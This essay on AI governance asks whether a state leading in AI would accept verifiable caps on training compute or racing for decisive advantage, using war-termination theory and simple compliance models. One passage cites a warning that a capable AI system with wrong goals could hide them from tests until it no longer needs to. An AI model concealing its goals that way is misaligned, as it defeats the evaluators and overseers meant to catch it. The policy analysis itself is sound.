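# Would the leaders in AI accept verifiable partial limits instead of seeking a decisive advantage?

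## What are the leaders in AI choosing between?

Several American companies say they want to build artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks, and Chinese developers are not far behind. A further step would be superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans in nearly all domains. Many researchers think that building it soon could end in catastrophe. For years, people have proposed slowing its development, and the more serious proposals include verification, ways for one party to check that another is keeping to an agreement.

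A simplified case shows the choice that such proposals present. One state, the leader, is some months ahead of another, the follower, which could still catch up. They are considering a draft treaty that would cap the amount of computation either may use to train an AI model (the training compute) and let each inspect the other's data centres. The leader can sign, which would freeze or shrink its lead and leave several dangers in place, or it can race on and hope to get so far ahead that the follower can no longer threaten it. Six months is a reasonable lead to assume. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) guess in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the nearest Chinese company would take about that long to catch up during an American pause.

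### What would racing on win?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He meant a lead, in technology and otherwise, "sufficient to enable [its holder] to achieve complete world domination", as quoted in Mateusz's critique of AI racing, written at the research group Convergence Analysis. People who favour racing mostly avoid Bostrom's phrase. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, of "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz treats all of these as one idea, which is slightly hasty in Amodei's case, since a state can be militarily superior without dominating anyone. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines the advantage as a position in which the holder gets its way across every lever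 of power and can continue to do so indefinitely. The common core, and the meaning of "decisive advantage" here, is a lead in AI large enough for its holder to impose its will on rivals and keep them from recovering.

The most direct way for a leader to use its lead in software would be to disable the follower's AI projects, with cyberattacks on data centres, sabotage of their power supply or corruption of training data. Sabotage tends to do little more than delay a programme. The Stuxnet worm, an American and Israeli operation, wrecked a good share of Iran's uranium centrifuges in the late 2000s but did not end the country's nuclear programme. A leader that relied on sabotage would have to keep repeating it, or be so far ahead that one delay was enough.

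It could also neutralise the follower's deterrent, meaning its ability to answer an attack with a devastating one of its own. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) considers how this could happen to the United States. Work on the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the navy plans to sail the class until late in the century. If AI speeds up science appreciably, an adversary might find ways to defeat such forces faster than the United States can modify them.

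*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a formula for what a working deterrent does. Suppose that a first strike succeeds with probability π and then wins a prize V. If it fails, retaliation costs D. Moving at all costs I, and waiting preserves the status quo, which counts as zero. The strike breaks even when πV − (1 − π)D − I = 0, so before it pays the prize has to reach

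V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

With invented values of D = 100 and I = 1, a strike with a 90% chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is above about 12. At a 10% chance, the prize must be above 910, so the leader waits. The paper's model of the AI race removes this reason to wait. It assumes that whoever first controls human-level AI dominates the other side in every domain, that no retaliation follows, and that waiting does nothing to make catastrophe less likely. The result depends on total domination, which is a strong assumption.

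The leader might also gain a decisive advantage without attacking anything, by outgrowing its rival. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives an example in which AI lets the American economy grow by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 per cent. If they start out equal, the American economy is about nine times larger after ten years, and America could defeat its rival whenever it chose. Most economists would not accept growth rates anywhere near these, but any lasting gap in growth would also widen the leader's advantage, only more slowly.

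None of the three routes is certain to exist in practice. Patell and Guest call it "not at all clear" that a decisive advantage is possible, because the leader would have to reduce the harm it expects from retaliation to a level it could bear, which would require many demanding technical conditions to hold at once. Mateusz adds that the United States failed in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being the stronger side by every measure. (Those wars are weaker evidence about a contest in which one side's weapons no longer work.) More usefully, he divides the case for racing into four claims: that AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive advantage, that it would be good for the United States to have it, that the United States can get it soon enough to justify the investment, and that racing remains the best bet once rivals react. Advocates usually argue for the last claim and assume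 the others. If the claim about timing is false, a leader could win the race and be able to win a war with heavy losses, but still be unable to dictate terms.

Rivals would react, too. The follower faces what writers on AI governance call the "rival AI deployment problem": a state has convincing evidence that a rival will soon, say within two years, be able to deploy advanced AI, and it fears for its own interests or survival. It can acquiesce, seek an agreement before deployment, or threaten coercion, which could range from sanctions to sabotage to air strikes. Major powers do not often acquiesce in threats of that size. As Patell and Guest stress, the follower only has to fear a decisive advantage, even an impossible one, to have a motive for preventive action, meaning force or sabotage used now to stop a rival from becoming more dangerous later. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of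 an AI Race* (2026) warns that, during the race, faster military AI leaves less time to decide in a crisis, and that a weaker state that is losing ground might be tempted to automate its nuclear launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

### What would signing leave in place?

The treaty in the example is a partial limit, which restricts some AI training or deployment to slow or bound development but doesn't remove every danger from the rival or from AI itself. The danger that remains when everyone complies is the limit's residual risk. A separate danger is cheating, usually called breakout, in which a party that agreed to a limit makes a secret or sudden advance. A leader considering whether to sign has to weigh both dangers, and the balance between them varies considerably with the limit's design.

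The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed cap on training compute. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that is about as worried about superintelligence as any organisation in the field. The draft measures training in FLOP, or single arithmetical operations. It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³. Developers must report runs above 10²² beforehand and submit to monitoring, while smaller runs are unrestricted. Nobody may keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities; that many cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. The chip limit supports the training limit, because 16 H100s running at full capacity would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. The United States and China would sit on the top-level executive council, each with a veto.

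People could keep using existing AI, and companies could keep building narrow products such as self-driving cars. But the cap is low enough that no developer could lawfully train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B again. By Scher and colleagues' figures, training them took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP respectively. The halt might last for decades, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would end the United States' technological lead.

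The main remaining risk is better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three every year. After four years at that rate, a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP could do what takes about 8 × 10²⁵ today. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to around two years of the average trend. The draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that banning research is normally a bad idea, and inspectors would have to check compliance largely through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Models trained before the treaty would remain in use, and states outside the deal might go ahead on their own. Because the treaty leaves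 the chips intact, a party that withdrew could restart quickly, whereas rebuilding from nothing might take it a decade or more. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders will eventually have to weigh the risk of someone else's covert project against abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, proposes a pause with a planned end in *AI 2040 Plan A*, a scenario it published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Semafor's description of the proposal as a temporary pause of frontier research fits only the opening, when both states declare their computing power and stop all new training while they negotiate. Training then resumes under "Total Research Transparency", which *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* calls the linchpin. The leading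 companies publish their algorithms, but not their trained models, and each side audits the other's data centres. The two governments also set a shared limit on AI capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they halt again, at about the level of the best human experts, and spend perhaps ten years on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue what people intend. If that fails, they can extend the halt.

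Plan A restricts far less than the MIRI draft does. Companies keep selling AI, data centres multiply, and the economy in the scenario eventually doubles about once a year. A leader would presumably find this attractive. But this growth is also the plan's weak point, because the new data centres stay out of dangerous research only for as long as the deal holds. The critic Tom Davidson calls this "dry tinder". Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who heads the project, accepts the concern. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, he said that a race that restarted after a failed deal might have ten or even a hundred times the computing power behind it. His team proposes building China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia, so that if the deal collapses each owner will destroy its machines before the other can seize them. It is hard to imagine a government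 agreeing to that. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that a badly run pause can leave the world worse off by using up the lead and the political will, although its author still thinks a naive slowdown is probably better than none.

Algorithmic progress is also a residual risk. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that open publication would spread the very discovery that makes giant data centres unnecessary. The reply was that Plan A tries hard to slow algorithmic progress, and that silencing researchers would damage public understanding of the dangers. Another risk is that a government breaks out of the deal using hidden chips. Astral Codex Ten reports the team's estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a project using the hidden remainder would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.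 *Additional research for Plan A* estimates that a competent Chinese diversion beginning a year before the deal would capture 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The discussion below it gives a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for detection. These are modelled guesses, and the team admits that its members' intuitions differed. Kokotajlo puts the overall chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15 per cent, but favours the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

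Conditions on deployment would restrict the leader least. Developers could train any model they like, but neither side could release a system, or use it in its economy or army, until it had passed agreed tests. A fuller version would also limit use to agreed purposes, allowing medical research but not weapons design, for example. Training, research and all use inside the laboratory would remain unrestricted, and most of the remaining risk comes from these activities. A company could use an unreleased model to build its successor, and a government that changed its mind could simply switch on a model that already exists. States outside the deal could release what they like. Tests can also miss the most important problems. Kokotajlo warns of hidden failures, in which a capable system with the wrong goals recognises this and conceals it until it no longer needs to. Scher and colleagues conclude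 that governments should call a halt before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards they would also have to control its use, by more invasive means.

Milder versions of each design are possible. One item on Kokotajlo's list of smaller steps would require companies to use 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and only the rest for research and development.

### Why would a promise not be enough?

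The leader could keep racing and promise to leave the follower in peace after it wins, but this promise would do little to reassure the follower. The obstacle is the commitment problem, which is that a party cannot credibly bind itself to keep a deal once its power or incentives have changed. The follower already knows that in a year the leader may be able to break its word without penalty.

Patell and Guest think the United States should still consider such promises, despite two obstacles. The first is the shift in power, since a penalty that looks heavy now may look trivial to a state with a decisive advantage. Other governments normally punish a broken promise in later dealings, but there may be no later dealings that matter. American voters might not mind a president who broke faith with Beijing to America's benefit. The second obstacle is that intentions change, because governments change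 and because the prospect of dominance may itself alter the people who have it. Patell and Guest see some hope in the follower's uncertainty. A follower that is unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether America will get one and whether America would use it to destroy another state's independence needs far less reassurance than one that is certain of all three.

Treaties have the same problem. The follower might sign, catch up while the cap protects it, and then break the agreement. The leader might sign, keep its chips ready, and leave when it suits. But unlike a bare promise, a partial limit, if it works, holds back the change in power that would make a breach worthwhile, and each side can look for signs of cheating while there is still time to respond.

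### Would it be wise, could anyone check it, would the leader accept it?

Whether a limit on AI would be wise, whether it could be checked and whether states would accept it are separate questions, but people easily mistake good evidence on one for evidence on another. Scher and colleagues argue mainly that a limit would be wise, because even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is intolerable. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) deals mainly with checking. It outlines workable approaches but warns that rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons would meet severe political resistance. Even if both are right, a state with a six-month lead might still refuse to sign.

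Scher and colleagues say that the political will to halt does not exist, and that as of mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to do so. They believe the will would come if leaders understood the danger, but they give little evidence for this. Kokotajlo thinks that about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that states could declare, and that the first checking equipment would cost less than ten billion dollars. Yet his team gives Plan A, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, so much of the doubt must be about whether the parties would agree. The Plan A scenario does not help resolve that doubt because, as Astral Codex Ten explains, it stipulates that America makes wise choices and requires only the other countries to behave believably. China's consent is fairly easy to motivate, since China is behind and an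 enforced tie would suit it. It is harder to explain why the leader would consent, which Plan A assumes.

A leading company faces a different choice, because it has no army and could not disarm a foreign state by itself. Patell and Guest expect that a government would do the disarming, perhaps with AI it had bought. The American government has already made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million, for military uses. A company must also contend with investors who want growth, competitors who would take its customers during a pause, and regulators who can forbid things or compel them. It cannot make its rivals stop by stopping itself, whereas a government can bind every company on its territory at once. Executives who fear the technology may still develop it. Scher and colleagues quote Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes "really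 quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation, and report that Elon Musk of xAI has indicated that he takes part because the race would go on without him. The Plan A team expects the leading companies to oppose its deal and to find patriotic reasons to do so.

Foreign governments may not distinguish between companies and states. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers took it as a measure of American state power. A company's decision to keep developing more powerful AI can therefore frighten a rival government much as a national programme would.

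Besides the quality of the limit, three groups of factors are likely to predict whether a leader of either kind would accept it. The first is what the leader would give up by signing, such as its lead, some growth and the secrets that inspectors might see, compared with what it could lose by continuing to race, which could include a war. The second is risk, which covers the chance that AI itself ends in catastrophe, how much of that chance a limit would remove, and how likely the other side is to break out of the limit undetected. The third is domestic politics, which covers who at home profits from the race, who can block an agreement, and whether the next government would keep it.

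## When do states settle instead of removing a rival's power to harm them?

A state at war has a choice much like the AI leader's. It can stop on terms that leave the enemy able to fight again, or it can carry on until the enemy can't. Political scientists who study how wars end, a subject they call war termination, start by asking why two sensible governments would ever fight.

### Why don't rational states always find a deal?

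Both sides know beforehand that war will destroy things. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) uses a toy example to show why this ought to make peace possible. Two players must divide $100. If they can't agree, they can fight, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each player, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

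The same holds for states. If state A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost the two sides c_A and c_B (as shares of the prize), then both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between

p − c_A and p + c_B

The range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting is as wide as the combined harm that fighting would do to them, so a deal exists as long as fighting does some harm. The argument assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling and that they can divide whatever is at stake. Fearon thinks the second assumption usually holds, since states can add money or other issues to a bargain.

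He finds two main reasons why rational states might still fail to reach the deal. One is that each government has private information about its own forces and resolve, and gains by exaggerating them. If both players in the example were certain of winning, each would hold out for $80, but there is only $100 to divide. Talking doesn't easily solve this, because a bluffing state would make the same claims as an honest one.

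The other reason is the commitment problem. Fearon pictures two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. People often keep bargains because the other side could punish them for cheating the next time they meet. The gunslingers can't rely on this, because the one who trusts wrongly may not live to punish the other.

A declining state is in a similar position, even if it doesn't expect an attack. In Fearon's account, it fears the peace that it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. German leaders in 1914 watched Russia's military power growing and worried about how Russia would use it in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks such a promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth making. (He doesn't claim that this fear produced the war by itself. Berlin also seems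 to have hoped that Russia would back down.)

Fearon also notes that a rising state can gain by limiting its own new strength, because doing so may spare it an attack. For this reason, European powers that won territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. A leader in AI that accepted a partial limit would likewise be giving up some strength to make an attack less likely.

### How much does the speed of the shift matter?

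Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that a single mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, lies behind several kinds of war. An example with invented numbers shows why speed matters as well as size.

Suppose that two states divide $100 a year for ten years, and either can start a war at any time. War destroys a fifth of all future income, and the winner takes the remaining $80 a year. The declining state has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war this year, but only a 30 per cent chance from next year onwards.

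If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.7 × $80 = $56 a year, or $560 over ten years. If it waits, the rising state will soon be able to get $56 a year by force and won't accept less, which leaves the declining state at most $44. Even if the rising state hands over the entire $100 in the first year, the declining state collects only $100 + 9 × $44 = $496, so it fights. Both would do better with a permanent split of $60 for the declining state and $40 for the rising state, but the rising state can't bind itself to accept $40 when it could take $56.

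If the same shift happened more slowly, at ten percentage points a year, the rising state could pay its rival $80 a year for the first four years and $44 a year after that, a total of $584. Neither side would gain by fighting at any point.

Powell's general condition compares two quantities. A deal must fail if the amount that the rising state can secure by force grows, from one round of bargaining to the next, by more than a war would waste. Write R for what the rising state could secure by fighting, D for what the declining state could secure, and B for everything there is to divide. Leaving out the discount that Powell applies to future income, the condition is

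R(next round) − R(now) > B − [R(now) + D(now)]

When the shift takes one year, the left side is $504 − $240 = $264, which exceeds the $200 on the right side, so the states go to war. When it takes four years, the first step adds only $48.

Sometimes the concession itself shifts the balance of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded a few small islands from Finland, and the Finns refused partly because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more. Powell builds on Fearon's later result that states need not fight over an asset that shifts power if they can transfer it in small enough pieces. They may still fight if a single piece, such as a mountain pass, would greatly change the military balance.

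Powell describes another way war can start, without a shift in power. A state has to keep spending money to deter a rival, whereas eliminating the rival costs a great deal but only once. If deterrence is expensive enough, a state may prefer to attack even though deterrence works. Eisenhower worried about this in 1953, when he considered the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely. A partial limit on AI would also require permanent inspection and readiness to respond, and a leader might tire of paying for both.

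Learning more about a rival leads to a settlement only if there is a deal both sides could accept. Powell points out that Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure what he wanted, and became more willing to fight as it found out. Shortly before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could not "see any way of accommodating him".

### When do states hold out for total victory?

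Reiter (2009), in *How Wars End*, examines how these two problems affect a war that has already begun. A government that loses battles learns that it is weaker than it thought and lowers its demands, while one that wins raises them. If lack of information were the only problem, wars would end once the two sides' expectations were close enough for them to settle.

But a government may doubt that the enemy will keep the peace. Reiter argues that such a government may fight on despite heavy costs and poor prospects, because total victory is the one outcome that doesn't rely on the enemy's word. The victor can annex the loser, occupy it or replace its government.

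Reiter's most striking case is Britain in May 1940. France was falling, the Soviet Union was on Germany's side, the United States was not close to entering the war, and Halifax wanted to explore peace terms. Churchill refused because, in Reiter's account, he expected Hitler to demand the navy and the colonies, which would have left Britain unable to resist whatever Hitler did next. Lincoln made a similar choice in the summer of 1864. He expected to lose the presidential election unless he made peace and gave up the emancipation of the Confederacy's slaves. He refused, partly because he feared that backing down would encourage the Southern states to break any settlement and demand full independence.

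Still, most wars end well short of total victory. In a review of Reiter's book, the political scientist Branislav Slantchev cites Reiter's finding that about a quarter of wars between 1815 and 1992 were "absolute". That count uses a broad definition, which includes conquest and annexation but also cases in which the victor installed a puppet regime or democratic institutions, or wrote pacifism into the loser's laws. Slantchev remarks that a loser that keeps enough independence to rearm hasn't really been eliminated.

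Estimating the chance that an AI leader would refuse to settle would require knowing how often states eliminated a rival when they feared it and were able to eliminate it. That share could be much higher or lower than the 25 per cent in this count. The wars counted include some in which nobody much distrusted a settlement and some that neither side could have won outright, and the count leaves out every dispute that governments resolved without fighting.

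Why, then, do states that distrust each other stop? Reiter has four reasons, as Slantchev sets them out:

- The fighting may convince a state that it can't win in the end.
- A state may see that carrying on would make its costs rise dramatically.
- It may capture something, such as strategic territory, that leaves the enemy less able to fight another war.
- A third party may guarantee the settlement and enforce some of its terms.

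In the last two cases, the state may distrust its rival as much as before, but it settles because a broken promise would now do it less harm. Reiter adds that total victory often disappoints. The victor may face a long insurgency, as the United States did in Iraq and Afghanistan, or find that it had overestimated the threat. Deterrence may also require much less sacrifice, as it did with the Soviet Union.

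### Does the theory hold up?

Slantchev finds the four reasons plausible but asks why states have to fight first. If governments can foresee that a war will become ruinous, divide up a strategic territory or invite a guarantor, they could do so before the war starts. He allows that hopelessness may be an exception, since it can take a defeat to reveal it. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) had raised the same difficulty about commitment problems in general. They proposed that after enough destruction, each side can credibly threaten to answer a surprise attack with a long war, and that this threat keeps the peace.

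The objection is a strong criticism of a theory about wars, but it is rather encouraging for AI. If captured assets and guarantors can settle a conflict without fighting, rivals could in principle arrange them in advance, and a treaty is an attempt to do that.

The dispute over Korea is more damaging to Reiter's argument. For the war's last 15 months the front barely moved and losses were heavy, while the only obstacle to a ceasefire was whether all prisoners had to be sent home. The two sides finally accepted roughly what they could have had more than a year earlier. Reiter argues that a full exchange would have returned far more soldiers to the Communist side, making it strong enough to break the peace. Slantchev knows of no evidence for this. Truman had publicly promised that no prisoner would have to go home against his will, apparently without considering how the Communists would react,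 and many on the American side treated the promise as a matter of principle. It was also unclear whether the returning men would have strengthened the Communist armies, given how the Soviet Union had punished its own returning prisoners after 1945.

Slantchev sketches another account, in which Mao kept fighting for domestic reasons, Stalin encouraged him while it was safe, and both reconsidered when Eisenhower seemed ready to extend the war into China. He doesn't insist on this account. Elizabeth Stanley, whose book he reviews alongside Reiter's, emphasizes changes in the governing coalitions. Slantchev's broader complaint is that a theory this sparse lets historians find its mechanism in almost any war, and the Korean case supports him.

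The Paraguayan War of 1864–70 is a harder test of the reasons for stopping, because the allies fought on after their losses had risen steeply and after they had captured the asset that mattered most. Argentina, Brazil and Uruguay agreed by treaty in 1865 not to lay down their arms until they had overthrown Paraguay's ruler, Francisco Solano López. In 1866, days after López met the Argentine president to discuss peace, the allies were badly defeated at Curupayty, but they kept to their demand. In 1868 they took Humaitá, the fortress that controlled the river route into the country, and early the next year they occupied the capital. Brazilian troops chased López for another year until they killed him.

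This fits Reiter's main claim that distrust pushes states towards total victory. But his theory doesn't specify how damaging a war must become, or how much a state must capture, before it will settle with an enemy it deeply distrusts. The Brazilian emperor's determination to be rid of López may explain Brazil's decision to keep fighting as much as any strategic calculation does.

### What would make an AI leader stop short?

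Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies Fearon's two problems to AI. Satellites can count a rival's military equipment and roughly measure its data centres, but they can't show which algorithms run inside them. The uncertainty will grow if companies keep their best models to themselves for longer, although well-placed spies would reduce it. Delaney is more worried about commitment, because he thinks a country that builds superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage. A rival might accept a share of the wealth from superintelligence instead of attacking first if it could trust the offer.

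Delaney doesn't discuss Reiter, but Reiter's reasons for stopping have fairly close counterparts in AI.

A leader in AI that comes to believe it cannot gain a decisive advantage resembles a warring state that loses hope of victory. Experts disagree widely about whether such an advantage is achievable. One reader replied to Delaney that he had looked into the question and put the chance below 10 per cent, because reliably defeating a nuclear deterrent is hard. A leader who accepted that figure would give up little by signing a limit. But it would also have less to fear from the follower, and might doubt that it needed a treaty. Its remaining reason to sign would be the danger from AI itself.

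The growing harm to an AI leader from racing would come from the follower's threats of sabotage or war, or from serious accidents with the leader's own systems. Governments can watch losses build up month by month in an ordinary war, but the worst harm in an AI race might come all at once, near the end. The leader would then have to stop because of a forecast, and governments have a poor record of accepting large, certain losses to avoid predicted ones.

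The leader would most want to capture computing power. A deal could give it some hold over the follower's chips, through inspectors, declared locations or a means of shutting them down. In the AI Futures Project's peaceful version of capture, each side would build its new data centres where the other could seize them. Of all the counterparts, this one looks the most usable, because neither side has to trust the other's good intentions. But Fearon's and Powell's warning about strategic territory applies here. Whatever makes the leader safe may expose the follower, who would want an equal hold in return. If so, the two sides would do better to exchange controls in small steps than all at once.

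The deal has no obvious guarantor. No third state can coerce both the United States and China, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let either country veto the executive council's decisions. Countries essential to the chip supply chain could threaten to cut off a side that cheated, but a cutoff would not hurt a project that already had enough chips. A guarantor could do nothing once one side had gained a decisive advantage.

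Delaney suggests two possible substitutes. One is much better lie detection, which could show whether political leaders mean to keep a treaty when they sign it, but would help less if they later changed their minds or a new government took over. The other is to train the AI to refuse to help its own country disempower others, perhaps through Constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles. Such an AI would act as a guarantor inside the leading country's own data centres. But the follower would need proof that the refusal was genuine and that the leading country couldn't train it away, and the leading country would be giving up part of what it was racing for.

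### Where does the comparison with war break down?

Armies learn about each other's strength by fighting, but an AI race has no battles. Rivals can study released products, count data centres and recruit spies, but none of this tests what a secret model could do against a real opponent. A leader could stage a demonstration, such as breaking into a well-defended network. But it might not want to because, as Fearon explains, a state that reveals how it would win gives the other side a chance to prepare. An intrusion works best on a target that doesn't know about the weakness. So a leader may be unable to prove its strength without losing some of it, and the follower may go on misjudging whether the leader is really ahead.

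Openness would remove some of this uncertainty, and Delaney favours more of it on balance. He admits that it could backfire if a country discovered that its rival was further ahead than it had feared. British opinion of Hitler changed in roughly this way in 1939.

AI may also shift power faster than anything in the historical record. The Russian growth that alarmed Berlin before 1914 took years, which left time for diplomacy. A six-month lead in AI is shorter than most arms control negotiations. In Powell's terms, the whole shift could happen between one round of bargaining and the next, as in the one-year version of the example, leaving no time for a series of payments or adjustments. This suggests that a partial limit has to slow the shift enough for each side to respond to one change before the next arrives, even if the balance of power still moves.

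How fast AI will shift power is uncertain. Another of Delaney's readers expects AI to look like a harmless commercial product for a long time, with military uses emerging gradually, as they did for computers. If that is right, the old cases are a better guide, and both sides will have more time to bargain than Delaney expects. But the follower might not notice the danger until it had little left to bargain with.

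The most important difference is how much victory is worth. The Allies' defeat of Germany in 1945 ended the threat from Germany, but a state that wins the AI race still has to control what it has built. If Fearon's example included a one-in-five chance that the winner's own weapon destroys the prize, fighting would be worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 100 − 20 = $20 to each player instead of $30, and both should accept worse terms than before to avoid it. This strengthens the case for a limit only to the extent that the limit makes the same disaster less likely, because a one-in-five chance of losing the prize under a peaceful split would make the deal less valuable too.

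## How much risk of catastrophe makes a limit better than trying to win?

The level of shared risk at which a leader prefers a limit depends on what it hopes to win and what it expects its rival to do. Predicting the choice requires knowing the decision-makers' own estimate of that risk, even if the estimate is wrong.

### Where is the threshold?

In *Part III* of a study of security devices for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) reduce the choice to one inequality. In their model, two rivals have agreed to a limit, and each can keep to it or secretly break it. If one side discovers that the other has cheated, it drops the limit too, and an unrestricted race begins.

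Keeping to the deal is worth 1, the value of the present balance of power with the danger from AI under control. Winning the race is worth W. Losing it and catastrophe are both worth 0. A catastrophe could be AI that escapes control, a war between the racers or disastrous misuse. The race ends in catastrophe with probability p. If it doesn't, the side that cheated first wins with probability q.

A cheat collects W only if the world avoids catastrophe and the cheat then wins. Complying is therefore the better choice when

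1 > qW(1 − p)

which is the same as

p > 1 − 1/(qW)

Suppose that winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the present balance (W = 1.5) and that whoever cheats first has a 75 per cent chance of winning (q = 0.75). Then qW is 1.125, and complying is better than cheating if the risk of catastrophe is above about 11 per cent.

Aarne and Petrie instead assume that W is at most 1.5 and p is at least 10 per cent, and find that the deal holds as long as q is below 0.74. The 10 per cent is loosely based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Since those answers allowed for the possibility that countries would cooperate, the figure for an uncontrolled race should be higher.

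W is more of a guess. If states valued territory and resources in proportion to the amount, winning would be worth 2 to 10 times the present balance. If they only wanted to keep what they have, winning would be worth little more than the present balance. Aarne and Petrie set W at 1.5 as a compromise, and warn that cheating becomes extremely tempting once W reaches 2.

They also write that complying pays, whatever the value of q, once p exceeds 1/W, but this doesn't follow from the inequality. Setting q to its maximum of 1 gives a threshold of 1 − 1/W, which equals 1/W only when W is 2. If W is 4, p would have to exceed 75 per cent, not 25 per cent, so the mistaken rule makes a deal look far more secure than it is when the prize is large.

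### What if the limit leaves some danger in place?

The deal in this calculation removes all danger. If a limit leaves a residual risk of r, complying is worth 1 − r, and the condition becomes

p > 1 − (1 − r)/(qW)

The figures below show how high the risk of catastrophe in a race must be before complying is better than racing, when q is 0.75. Neither the figures nor this extension is in Aarne and Petrie's paper.

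| Value of winning (W) | No residual risk | 5% residual risk | 15% residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| 1.5 | 11% | 16% | 24% |
| 2 | 33% | 37% | 43% |
| 4 | 67% | 68% | 72% |

The last column matches Kokotajlo's estimate of the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A. A limit that dangerous can still be worth accepting if the race is dangerous enough. If Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of catastrophe applied to a race, the threshold for accepting a perfectly safe limit would fall within that range at W = 1.5 and above it at W = 2.

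The leader's ambition matters much more than the quality of the limit. Removing 15 points of residual risk lowers the threshold by 13 points when W is 1.5, but by only 5 points when W is 4. Even an almost perfect limit might not interest a leader who badly wants to dominate.

The analysis so far assumes that both sides have already signed. Aarne and Petrie treat the decision to join as the same choice, except that q is now the chance of winning from one's present position. They suggest that a leader with an 80 per cent chance might still join. If winning is worth 1.5 times the present balance (W = 1.5), that requires a risk of catastrophe above about 17 per cent, well over their working figure of 10 per cent. At 10 per cent, racing is worth 0.8 × 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.08, so the follower would have to offer concessions worth about 8 per cent of the present balance, which Aarne and Petrie allow for.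 The follower, with a 20 per cent chance of winning, would sign even if AI posed no danger, unless winning were worth more than five times the present balance. This supports the view that the leader's consent is harder to get.

Counting defeat and extinction as equally bad is also odd. Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind, as Katzke and Futerman recall in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). The Cold War slogan "better dead than red" expressed the opposite preference. Aarne and Petrie concede that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If losing is worth 0.5 instead of 0, the threshold at W = 1.5 rises from 11 to 20 per cent, because the racer has less to fear from coming second. But a betrayed leader would also lose less, which makes signing less frightening.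 Overall, a milder view of defeat favours signing only if the leader thinks betrayal more likely than losing the race.

### Why do models of the race disagree?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, examines an earlier decision, whether to speed up at all. In its model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can substitute for human thinking in most economic and military work. The country that builds it gets A, and the other gets a smaller amount, B. If both go at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose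 c because of the added danger.

Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. It pays when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

With invented values of A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, the left side is 0.3 × 80 = 24. If c is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 50, although mutual restraint would give each 60. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the paper's title. If c is 30, a country that accelerates alone gets 54, less than the 60 from mutual restraint, so restraint can last.

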